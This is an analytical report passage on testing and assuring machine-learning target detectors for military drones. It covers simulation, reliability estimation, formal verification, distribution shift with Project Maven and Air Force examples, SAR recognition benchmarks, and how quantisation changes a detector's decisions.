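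In a mixed-fidelity programme, testers use cheap, crude models for most runs and expensive, realistic tests for a few. They might begin by modelling only an aircraft's motion and an assumed error in the target's position, without images. Next they could feed rendered video to the actual edge device on a bench, then fly the real camera over real vehicles with no warhead, and finally carry out a few complete attacks. Testers can use the results of each step to decide what to test in the next, more expensive one.

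Live flights can also correct the simulator's estimate. Suppose 10,000 simulated attacks produce a 92 per cent hit rate. Testers then fly 50 real attacks and hit 44 times, or 88 per cent. When they recreate the same 50 attacks in the simulator, it predicts 46 hits, or 92 per cent. The simulator overestimates the hit rate on those flights by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 88 per cent.

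That is the same figure the live flights gave alone, but its precision depends on how well simulation and reality match on individual flights. If they disagree on two of the 50, the standard error (a measure of the estimate's likely distance from the truth) is about 2.8 percentage points. The 50 live flights alone would give 4.6 points, and the team would need nearly 140 to match the combined result. If the totals are the same but the simulator is wrong about ten flights, the standard error rises to about 6.3 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulator. A simulator with the right average can still be useless for this purpose. The method also helps little with failures that happen once in 1,000 attacks, because 50 live flights will probably include none to check the simulator against.

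For vision systems, the hardest part to simulate is usually the image. Rendered scenes often lack dirt on the lens, sensor noise, blur from vibration and blockiness from video compression. They may also reuse a few textures for every tree and wall. People ignore these differences, but a neural network may depend on them. If developers train and test a detector with the same digital model of a truck, it can learn details of that model which no real truck has, and the simulated score will be too high. But a real vehicle can also be easier to detect than its rendered copy, so testers cannot correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount.

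In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues collected training images for an underwater robot's detector in a large simulated pool, then tested the robot in a different simulated tank, built to the dimensions of their real one. This shows whether the detector has merely memorised a scene. Because both environments came from the same simulator, the test cannot expose faults common to all its images.

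Developers can narrow the gap between simulated and real images by randomising textures, lighting and camera faults during training, so that real images fall within the range of variation the network has learned from. Testers can measure the remaining gap by photographing real scenes, rebuilding them in the simulator and comparing the detector's output on each pair. This gap is one form of distribution shift, the difference between the data developers used and the data a system receives in use.

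### Weighting failures by how often they matter

Tests that deliberately cover rare conditions still leave the problem of calculating one failure rate for a mission. Dong and colleagues, a team from the University of Liverpool and other universities with two co-authors at Dstl, published a method for this in 2022. It depends on an operational profile, which describes how likely each possible input is in use. They divide all possible inputs into small cells, estimate the failure rate in each cell, multiply it by the probability that an input in use falls in that cell, and add the results:

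λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λ is the probability that the model misclassifies the next random input, Opᵢ is the share of use that falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the failure rate in that cell. As an example with three very large cells, suppose a detector fails on 1 per cent of vehicles on open roads, 8 per cent along tree lines and 40 per cent in snow. If those cells make up 70, 25 and 5 per cent of its use, the overall failure rate is 0.7 + 2 + 2 = 4.7 per cent. If the unit moves north and the shares become 45, 15 and 40 per cent, the failure rate rises to 17.7 per cent with no change to the detector.

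The real cells are far smaller. In their simplest demonstration, Dong and colleagues classify points on a square into two groups. The closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they choose cells 0.004 wide, which gives 62,500 cells. They estimate each cell's share of use from the density of the collected points, and its failure rate by running the model on random points in the cell and counting the errors. They then combine these estimates and their uncertainties into an upper confidence bound on λ.

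The method estimated a failure rate of 0.49 per cent, with a 97.5 per cent upper bound that also rounded to 0.49, but the model's error on the ordinary test set was 1.8 per cent. If the test points followed the operational profile, both figures should estimate the same quantity, so the gap needs explaining. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the model's robustness: small changes to an input rarely change the model's output.

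The method's treatment of cells that contain no data probably also contributes to the gap between test error and estimate. Nobody knows the true label in an empty cell, so the method accepts the label that the model predicts most often there. A model that is consistently wrong throughout the cell is therefore given a failure rate of zero there. Results on the three synthetic datasets are consistent with this explanation. The gap was widest where data were relatively sparse (a test error of 8 per cent against an estimate of 0.8 per cent) and narrowest where they were dense (0.79 per cent against 0.52 per cent). The tight bound does not account for this error, because it covers only the uncertainty that the method models.

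Dong and colleagues state several assumptions that the method needs. Every cell must be small enough to have only one correct label, and it must be possible to work out that size from the available data. The data must follow the operational profile. They concede that this may not hold in practice, because developers usually collect balanced training sets and the conditions of use may be unknown or may change. The model must do better than random guessing in every cell, and inputs must be spread evenly within each cell. The estimates for different cells must also be independent, although a detector that fails on one snowy image will probably fail on similar ones.

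Images require further compromises. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and even splitting each number's range in half would produce 2^196,608 cells. The team therefore uses a second neural network to compress each image into eight numbers, estimates the operational profile in that smaller space, and tests a random sample of cells around reconstructed images. It assumes that this sampling is the main source of uncertainty. The compression blurs the background, which the team considers less important. The team also removed images with more than one labelled object, though a military detector would have to process many such images.

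Despite these limits, the calculation can help engineers choose between models. The team tried it on a physical ground robot that recognised five traffic signs. Training the model on deliberately disturbed images, a common way to improve robustness, cut its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The reliability estimate showed that this loss could outweigh the gain in robustness, which a robustness score alone would not have shown. However, a prediction of wrong strikes in a war can be no more accurate than the operational profile it is based on, and an enemy can deliberately change that profile.

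### How to prove something about a network

Testing checks a sample of inputs, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to draw a conclusion about every input in a stated set. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, can be illustrated with a single artificial neuron. The neuron takes two pixel brightnesses, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. It computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.5 and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative, a rule called ReLU. In this example, an output above zero means "vehicle".

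With *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.2, the output is 0.5. If each brightness can vary by up to 0.1, the lowest possible output comes from the smallest *x*₁ and the largest *x*₂, and is 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. The highest is 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.8. Every output lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the neuron classifies all of the infinitely many inputs in this range as "vehicle". If each brightness can vary by up to 0.2, the lowest output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The proof fails, and the input (0.4, 0.4) is a counterexample.

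In a full network, the computer passes such ranges from layer to layer, and they become too wide. Suppose two neurons both output *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two values as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the input. They also split a hard problem into cases, for example according to whether a neuron outputs zero. Each split can double the number of cases, so a verifier may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

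### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

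Researchers propose the verification problems with current tools in mind, and many of the networks are tiny or do not process images. A success rate of 94 per cent therefore does not mean that verifiers can handle 94 per cent of useful networks. On one deliberately difficult set, the winner solved 38 of 60 problems.

The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 input values. The competition's object detector is much further from a fielded one. Its designers replaced the main part of YOLOv2, an older relative of the detector on Scaleout's drone, with a much smaller network. That network takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a common 640-by-640 input has about 150 times as many. The property to prove is that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough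 confidence, which does not rule out new false alarms elsewhere in the image.

Networks that are easier to verify may be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include classifiers that their developer trained to be easier to verify. The training images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. The standard-width network trained to tolerate changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255 classified 84 per cent of test images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66 per cent of them. For changes of 8 levels, the figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent.

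Verifiers can be wrong. The competition organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. In the longer term, the organisers want a tool to produce a proof that another program could check whenever it reports that a property holds. Even a correct proof applies only to the network that the verifier examined, and the drone may run a compressed copy.

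### Why a proof about pixels does not cover snow

Most of the image problems concern small changes to a single photograph, but snow changes an image far more. It might raise a pixel on a dark green truck from brightness 60 to 230, a change of 170 levels, and it also hides edges and covers the ground. Proving that the detector tolerates changes of 2 or even 8 levels does not show that it will recognise the truck under snow.

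Allowing larger changes does not solve the problem. A set that lets every pixel change by up to 170 levels includes the snowy truck, but it also includes uniform grey images and pictures of other objects. No detector should answer "truck" for all of them. Dong and colleagues put the safe radius for CIFAR-10 at about 0.106 of the brightness range, or 27 levels. Beyond that, one set may contain images with different correct labels, so the property to be proved may be false even for a perfect classifier.

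Changes in the camera's position are just as hard to cover. In one set of competition problems, entrants must determine whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves by about 0.00001 metres. The winner solved 99 of the 100 problems, proving 93 and finding counterexamples to six. A drone flying at 20 metres a second moves more than 60,000 times that distance between one frame and the next.

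A more promising approach is to attach an image generator to the network and verify both together. A few numbers control the generator, such as the distance to a vehicle and some features of the surroundings, and the verifier checks a range of those numbers instead of every possible pixel change. Ladner and colleagues include a set of such problems, with images of 32 or 64 pixels a side. The task is to prove or disprove that a network's estimate of the distance to a vehicle stays close to the distance given to the generator. The winner solved 20 of the 21 problems, but 12 of its answers were counterexamples. A generator of snow or smoke could support similar proofs, but they would cover only the snow and smoke that the generator can draw, so the gap between simulated and real images would remain.

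Verification is more useful where a network has few inputs and each one has a physical meaning. The competition's ACAS Xu problems involve 45 small networks, each of which takes five inputs about an aircraft's situation and advises how to turn to avoid a collision. Three tools solved all 186 problems. Another set tests whether a controller keeps a simplified quadrotor drone stable, and the winner solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. These problems use a small network to approximate the physics of the drone's motion, so somebody still has to check that approximation against flights.

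An assurer may be able to prove properties of a drone's flight controller that nobody can yet prove of its detector. These proofs don't cover whether the controller's inputs are correct. If the detector mistakes a van for a launcher and the software doubles its estimate of the distance, a provably stable controller will still fly the drone towards the wrong place.

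## Why does accuracy fall when conditions change?

Engineers can predict how often a detector will fail in a snowier region if they have measured its failure rate in snow. Often they have not measured it, because they had no snowy images to train or test the detector with. How much accuracy the detector loses, and whether engineers can restore it, depends on what has changed.

### Covariate, prior and concept shift

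Covariate shift is a change in what the images look like while the correct label for any given image stays the same. A new camera, a new season or a steeper viewing angle can cause it. A perfect detector would still recognise a T-72 tank under snow, but a real one has learned only the features that separated the classes in its training images, and snow may hide them. Usage varies, and *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats covariate shift, distributional shift and domain shift as synonyms.

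Prior shift is a change in how common each class is, while members of each class look the same as before. If an enemy loses half its launchers in the first month of a war and hides most of the rest, a drone will fly over far more empty ground for each launcher it passes.

Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same image. A captured enemy tank looks the same but is no longer hostile. If a workshop builds a rocket launcher into a closed lorry, the correct label for an image of that lorry may change from "civilian lorry" to "launcher". Extra training images cannot fix this if the image does not show which label is correct. Somebody has to change the label or give the software other information, such as where each side's vehicles are.

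### What rarer targets do to precision

The effect of prior shift is the easiest to calculate. If a detector has recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*, and a share *π* of the objects it examines are targets, then

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

A detector with 90 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false alarm rate has a precision of about 98 per cent when half the objects are targets, and about 31 per cent when one in a hundred is a target. In the second case, out of 1,000 objects, it marks 9 of the 10 targets and about 20 of the 990 other objects as targets.

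Prior shift also makes the confidence scores wrong. Suppose that on a balanced test set, 90 per cent of detections with a score of 0.9 are correct, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one object in a hundred is then a target, there are 99 other objects for each target instead of one, so the odds fall by a factor of 99, to 1 to 11. A detection with a score of 0.9 now has about an 8 per cent chance of being correct. An engineer who wants at least even odds has to raise the threshold to 0.99, which will reduce recall.

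This correction requires no retraining, but it requires the new share of targets, which in a war is usually a guess. A commander who believes one object in 20 is a target will expect 70 per cent precision, but will get 31 per cent if the true share is one in 100. The formula also assumes that recall and the false alarm rate have stayed the same, which is doubtful if the detector has moved to a different landscape.

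### The Air Force experiment and Project Maven

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program that had gone wrong (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021). According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed it at an angle. The Air Force then switched to a different sensor, and the program had to find several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 per cent.

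The 90 per cent figure is the program's own confidence. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so the size of the drop is unknown. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so nobody outside the project can tell which change caused the drop. The test does show that a confidence threshold offers little protection when the scores are wrong. If most scores were near 0.9, a rule that rejected everything below 0.8 would have let most of the errors through.

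The figures for Project Maven come from operations as well as tests. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and later expanded it into a targeting system that combines many sources of data. According to The Kyiv Independent's summary of figures Bloomberg published in 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 84 and 60 per cent figures, but for objects in general, and adds that the training data came disproportionately from deserts. Neither account gives soldiers' accuracy in snow, so we can't tell how much of the drop human analysts would also have shown. Neither reports false alarms.

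Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in deserts fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green. In Ukraine, she said, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. The software failed to recognise tanks, could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, and could not find objects in snow. The US military gathered satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and sent them to its contractors for retraining. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes an effort to retrain the algorithms overnight, while Manson told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both accounts can be true if each round of retraining took a night and the recovery needed many rounds.

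The Air Force program was an experiment, and contractors have retrained Maven's algorithms since 2022, so these percentages don't estimate how current systems perform. But the problem persists. Manson says that the US military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and that accuracy is still lower than anyone would like. One drop of sea spray can disrupt tracking on a drone boat with a single camera.

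### Standard and extended operating conditions

Simpson's and Manson's figures do not separate the causes of the fall in accuracy. Researchers in automatic target recognition can separate them by testing under two kinds of conditions. Their field builds software to detect and classify objects, such as vehicles, in radar or infrared images. Under standard operating conditions, the training and test images come from nearly the same circumstances. Under extended operating conditions, the testers deliberately change something, such as the viewing angle, the version of the vehicle or the amount of noise.

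Much of this work uses synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into an image and works at night and through cloud. The usual dataset is MSTAR, a US collection from the 1990s that shows ten types of military vehicle. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes the usual tests. In the standard test, the depression angle (the angle at which the radar looks down) is 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images. In the extended tests, the angle for the test images may be 30 or 45 degrees. These steeper angles change the image considerably. On flat ground, a vehicle 3 metres tall casts a radar shadow about 11 metres long at 15 degrees but only 3 metres long at 45 degrees.

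A thermal infrared camera records heat, so a tank with a warm engine looks different from the same tank after a night in a field. Around dawn and dusk, a vehicle and the ground behind it can briefly reach the same temperature, and the vehicle's outline almost vanishes. A cold tank at dawn is an extended condition for a detector trained on vehicles with running engines at midday.

Modern networks score about 99 per cent on MSTAR's standard test, which leaves little room to compare them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), from China's National University of Defense Technology, therefore built a harder dataset, described in *ATRNet-STAR*. They used a drone-mounted radar to record 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that three networks classified correctly. A random guess would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. ConvNeXt is a general image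 classifier that was first trained on photographs. HDANet is trained to outline the vehicle as well as classify it, and SARATR-X was first trained on a large collection of radar images. Liu and colleagues developed both HDANet and SARATR-X.

| What differs between training and test | ConvNeXt | HDANet | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard conditions) | 96.0 | 89.1 | 96.4 |
| Radar band | 88.4 | 79.5 | 89.2 |
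| Polarisation of the radar waves | 83.1 | 63.1 | 84.6 |
| Depression angle (15° to 30–60°) | 43.1 | 32.9 | 39.9 |
| Direction from which the radar sees the vehicle | 21.1 | 16.4 | 26.4 |
| Scene (open ground to city, factory and woodland) | 16.5 | 33.6 | 19.5 |

ConvNeXt's accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points when the radar band changed and by about 80 when the scene changed. Calling such a network "robust" is therefore meaningless without naming the condition. Accuracy under standard conditions is also a poor guide to which network to choose. One vision transformer had the lowest accuracy under standard conditions, at 76.4 per cent, but the highest when the viewing direction changed, at 29.0 per cent.

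Detectors also lost accuracy. YOLOv8's mean average precision fell from 86.1 per cent under standard conditions to 26.2 per cent in new scenes. The small model on Scaleout's drone is from the same series, but it works on ordinary camera images, so these figures do not apply to it.

Accuracy can fall much less on aerial photographs. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks to recognise types of scene from above, then tested them on a collection that other researchers had made elsewhere. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a small network, fell from 98.2 to 84.4 per cent, while that of a vision transformer fell from 98.8 to 91.5 per cent. Even so, ResNet-18 made almost nine times as many errors per image on the new collection as on the original one. Recognising a whole scene is also easier than recognising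 one vehicle in it.

Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that such a test mixes several kinds of change. *RSPDBench* (2026) makes the same criticism of many benchmarks for satellite and aerial imagery. A simulator can separate the causes by letting a tester change only the weather. For *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025), Ngu, Taparia and Bastian simulated six sets of aerial images, each in different weather, and trained one detector on each set.

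### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

Accuracy fell by 80 points in a new scene, even though the scene does not alter a vehicle's shape. To find out why, Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central square of each MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. A network will use any cue that separates the classes, and researchers have known since the mid-2000s that MSTAR's training and test images share the same ground clutter.

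The newer dataset has the same weakness. With the vehicle removed, the network scored 63.3 per cent under standard conditions. Shaya checked whether the position of the blank square could explain this score, but a network given only the position scored 5.2 per cent.

He then trained a network on open ground and tested it in the city, factory and woodland scenes. Its accuracy was 96.8 per cent on images of the training scenes held back from training, and 22.8 per cent in the new scenes. When he repeated the experiment with everything except the vehicle blanked out, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent. The background therefore caused only a small part of the loss. Buildings and trees also hide parts of the vehicle, cast radar shadows across it and add echoes, and blanking out the background does not undo these effects.

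Part of the gap may come from a starting score that is too high. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle taken from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates. The standard test in ATRNet-STAR divides the images at random, so near-copies of many test images are probably in the training set. An assurer who sees a high score under standard conditions should first ask how the developers divided the data, and then how far the score falls.

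### Why theory rarely predicts the drop

It would help to be able to calculate the loss before anyone flies in the new conditions. The best-known theoretical result is an upper limit that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010:

*e*(use) ≤ *e*(training) + *D* + *λ*

Here *e*(training) is the model's error rate on the kind of data it was trained on, and *e*(use) is its error rate in the new conditions. *D* is the distance between the two domains, measured as the largest difference between them in how often any two models of the same type disagree. *λ* is the lowest total error across both domains that any single model of that type could achieve.

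The proof compares the deployed model with that best single model. In the new conditions, the deployed model's error is at most the best model's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most *D* higher than it was on the training data, where it was at most the sum of the two models' errors. Adding these terms gives the limit.

*D* is hard to estimate, as *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out, because it requires a search for the worst possible pair. With large neural networks, that pair can disagree completely in the new conditions. For example, one network could separate vehicles from empty ground, while another gives the same answers except over white ground, where it reverses them. They agree on every desert image and disagree on every snowy one, so *D* is 1 and the formula allows an error rate above 100 per cent. The deployed detector might fail on 5 per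 cent of snowy images or on 70 per cent and still be within that limit.

The other extra term, *λ*, is no easier to measure. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that this usually requires at least some labelled data from the new domain. An engineer with enough labelled images from the new conditions can run the detector on them and count the errors instead. Developers often assume that *λ* is small, although *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) warns against ignoring it. Concept shift makes *λ* large. If the same picture of a tank means "hostile" in one place and "friendly" in another, no model given only the picture can be right in both.

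### More data, and where it has to come from

Retraining on images from the new place has the clearest record of success. In Maven's first field trial, in the Middle East in 2017, the software correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60 per cent of the time in the first days. After just over a week and a handful of updates, it reached about 80 per cent, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Gains in one place did not carry over to the next, and accuracy later collapsed in the Philippines and Ukraine. Labelling the images is also expensive. Manson says the US agency overseeing part of Maven has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

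Shaya used depression angles to test whether more varied training data would prevent this fall in accuracy. He trained each network on 230 images per vehicle type, taken from one, two or three angles, and tested it at an angle missing from its training images. Accuracy depended mainly on the gap to the nearest training angle, averaging 57 per cent at a gap of 15 degrees, 39 per cent at 30 and 26 per cent at 45. Adding angles did not help. At a 15-degree gap, networks trained on one angle averaged 57.9 per cent, and those trained on three averaged 56.3 per cent.

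The fixed budget matters because each extra angle left fewer images for the others. But more images from the wrong angle may not help much either. Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on about 600 images per type, all at 15 degrees, and Shaya trained a version of it on 230. The model trained on the larger set was about 9 percentage points more accurate at 30 degrees and 4 points more accurate at 45, but no more accurate at 60. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different test sets and training methods. It suggests that variety helps when it brings the training data closer to the conditions of use, but developers can do this only for conditions they have anticipated.

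Updating the training data for only some vehicle types can reduce accuracy on the rest. Shaya gave 30 vehicle types training images at the test angle and left the other ten without any. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy on those ten fell to 9.0 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had images at that angle. The network assigned 89.5 per cent of their images to one of the 30 familiar types, apparently because it had learned that anything seen from that angle must be one of them. An army that retrains its detector on snow images of only its enemy's most common vehicles could make it worse at recognising rare vehicles and ambulances in snow. An overall score would hide this loss, because accuracy on the 30 familiar types was 68.6 per cent in Shaya's test.

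Shaya suggests that a system, which can normally measure its viewing angle, check how far that angle is from the nearest training image of each vehicle type and pass the decision to an analyst if the gap is large. A munition without a link cannot reach an analyst, so it would have to hold fire. The safeguard also works only for conditions that the system can measure. These include a drone's height and angle, but not how unfamiliar a camouflage pattern is.

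### Synthetic images, adaptation and foundation models

Real images of enemy equipment are scarce, so developers often make artificial ones. They can render a 3D model of a launcher from any angle, in any light and under any camouflage net, with perfect labels. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) reports that earlier studies found clear gains when synthetic images supplemented real ones. Synthetic images are less dependable on their own. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) describes a significant loss of performance as common when detectors trained on synthetic images are used on real ones. According to *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025), the usual remedies are to mix real images into the training set or to finish training on them, but both still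 require real images. Rendered images can prepare a detector for conditions such as snow on a launcher, but only if developers think to include them.

Domain adaptation needs images from the new conditions but no labels for them. One common method trains a second network to predict, from the detector's internal features, whether an image came from the old domain or the new one, and trains the detector until those predictions fail. This reduces the distance between the domains, but it can increase the irreducible term. Suppose half the desert images show launchers and only 1 per cent of the snowy ones do. If the detector labels the desert images perfectly and the features from both sets have exactly the same distribution, it must also label half of the snowy images as launchers. At least 49 per cent of the snowy images would then be false alarms. The method is therefore risky when prior shift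 and covariate shift happen together, as they easily can in a war.

Foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then adapt to a task, may cope better with unexpected conditions. SARATR-X was trained on about 180,000 radar images. It handled changes of band and polarisation well, as the table shows, but performed poorly in new scenes. In Shaya's tests, it relied on the background more than ConvNeXt did. The two were almost level on complete images, but SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher when the vehicle was removed. In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 per cent and ConvNeXt 22.8 per cent, both far too low to be usable. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, so the ranking probably depends on how each team trained the networks.

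Results for aerial and satellite photographs are similar. *REOBench* (2025) applied twelve kinds of image corruption to foundation models for Earth observation and found significant losses in accuracy, although models trained on images and text together lost less. *RSPDBench* argues that the severity of these corruptions does not match real sensor specifications, so the advantage of image-text models may not carry over to a damaged lens or a cheap replacement camera.

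A method that helps with one kind of shift can also reduce accuracy under another. HDANet, which learns to outline the vehicle, scored twice as high as ConvNeXt in new scenes but did worse in every other row of the table. A developer who had prepared for new scenes would have chosen HDANet, then lost an extra 10 points if the change turned out to be a steeper angle.

Testers can't sample conditions that nobody thought of, but they can imitate them by withholding all images from a region or season from the developers before development starts, then testing the finished detector on those images once. If they do this with several regions in turn, the worst result gives a rough idea of how badly the detector might perform in an unfamiliar place. For a specific operation, there is no substitute for labelled images from the area itself. Someone has to fly a camera over the area beforehand to collect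 them, because a munition that destroys itself on impact doesn't bring any back.

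## Do results from a workstation hold on the device?

Labelled images from the area of an operation show how well a detector will work there only if testers run them through the version that will run on the aircraft. Developers usually train and test a detector on a workstation, then shrink it and convert it for a small chip. The converted model is a different program and can give a different result for the same image.

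### From the trained model to the fielded one

Developers can change a model in several ways before it runs on the drone. Pruning removes weights, the numbers a network learns during training, that have little effect on its output. Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, and often does the same for activations, the values that pass from layer to layer as the network processes an image. A compiler then translates the network into instructions for one type of chip, and may merge layers or change the order of additions to save time.

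Pruning and distillation usually involve more training, so developers tend to treat the result as a new model and test it again. Quantising and compiling a finished model may take only minutes and need no training, so developers can easily assume that the old test results still apply.

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. If an engineer spreads them evenly over a range of −6 to 6, neighbouring values are 12/255, or about 0.047, apart. An activation of 1.00 becomes 1.01, the nearest available value, and an activation of 9 becomes 6, the highest. Widening the range to −12 to 12 would preserve the 9, but the steps would double to 0.094 and all other values would become less precise. With 4 bits there are only 16 values, so the steps in the original range are 0.8 wide and 1.00 becomes 1.2.

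The engineer knows the weights in advance, but the activations depend on the image. In static quantisation, the engineer runs a set of calibration images through the network, records the activations and sets the range from them. If all these images show dry fields and the range stops at 6, low sun on snow might produce activations of 7, 9 and 15, which the network would all treat as 6. A clean test set that also showed only dry fields would not reveal the problem. Dynamic quantisation avoids this by resetting the range for each image, but it takes extra time.

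### Equal accuracy can hide different decisions

Suppose a detector and its compressed copy each classify 900 of 1,000 vehicles correctly. The copy could still misclassify 40 vehicles that the original got right, correctly classify 40 that the original got wrong, and give a different wrong answer for another 10. The disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which the two models give different answers, would then be 9 per cent, although their accuracy is identical. If most of the 40 new errors were ambulances labelled as launchers, the copy would be far more dangerous than the original.

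*Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) points out that two models could in principle each have 50 per cent accuracy on a yes-or-no question and disagree every time. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that in language models, about as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changes.

In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) counted how often quantized (lower-precision) versions of eight networks disagreed with the originals. Converting one wildlife classifier to 16 bits changed 216 of its predictions on pictures from unfamiliar cameras but left its accuracy on them unchanged. An 8-bit digit classifier disagreed with the original on 14 of 10,000 clean images and on 542 of 10,000 with simulated fog, although its accuracy in fog changed by only 0.78 percentage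 points. Shifted data, such as the foggy images, produced more disagreements than ordinary test data in 241 of 294 comparisons.

Most disagreements occur when the top two classes have similar scores, because a small rounding error can then reverse their order. A confidence threshold would remove many disagreements, but not all. On one set of small colour photographs, Hu and colleagues found 226 disagreements in which the top class scored more than 0.95 above the second. Retraining the original model on the images that caused disagreements did not reduce the total, because new disagreements replaced the old ones.

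Without labels, testers can still measure how often the original model and its compressed copy disagree, which is useful where labelled images are scarce. Every error that compression introduces is a disagreement, so the copy's error rate can exceed the original's by at most the disagreement rate. If the two models disagree on 2 per cent of unlabelled images from a new region, compression lowers accuracy on those images by at most 2 percentage points. The disagreement rate doesn't measure how accurate the original is on them. For a detector, testers must also decide how closely two boxes have to overlap to count as the same answer.

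Comparing the two models' raw outputs is a poor substitute for comparing their decisions. Cruz Romero (2026), in *Proxy Metrics Can Hide Downstream Collapse*, quantised a model that outlines cells in microscope images. At 8 bits, its raw outputs had a cosine similarity of 0.944 to the original's (1 means the same direction), but it found no cells in 89 of 245 images. The failure rate varied greatly with the type of image, from none of 47 in one collection to 63 of 99 in another.

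### Quantised detectors in noise and blur

*Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) compares the usual 32-bit version of YOLO12, a newer relative of the detector on Scaleout's drone, with 16-bit and 8-bit versions. The team tested five sizes of the model on everyday photographs, both clean and with added noise, blur, low contrast or heavy image compression. They scored each version by mean average precision, averaged over overlap requirements from 50 to 95 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points the score fell with static 8-bit quantisation. The figures in the noise columns are calculated from the relative losses the team reported.

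| Detector size | 32-bit score, clean images | Loss at 8 bits, clean | Loss at 8 bits, light noise | Loss at 8 bits, stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40.5 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Small | 47.6 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Medium | 52.3 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Large | 53.5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Extra-large | 55.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 |

Quantisation reduced the nano model's score on clean images by nearly a fifth, the largest loss of any size, and this is the model most likely to fit on a small drone. Noise did not increase that loss, partly because the 32-bit version also did badly in noise, falling to 16.5 in the stronger setting. Larger models often lost more from quantisation on noisy images than on clean ones. Blur reduced the 8-bit and 32-bit scores by similar proportions in every size except the extra-large. Low contrast and heavy image compression typically reduced scores by less than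 2 per cent.

Karimov and colleagues also tried replacing half of the 1,000 calibration images with degraded ones. This improved the extra-large model's performance on noisy images, but lowered its score on clean images by another 1.7 points. It made little consistent difference to the other sizes. For three of them, the scores on clean images were the same to four decimal places with either set of calibration images, which suggests that the new images hardly changed the ranges. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether better-chosen calibration images would help.

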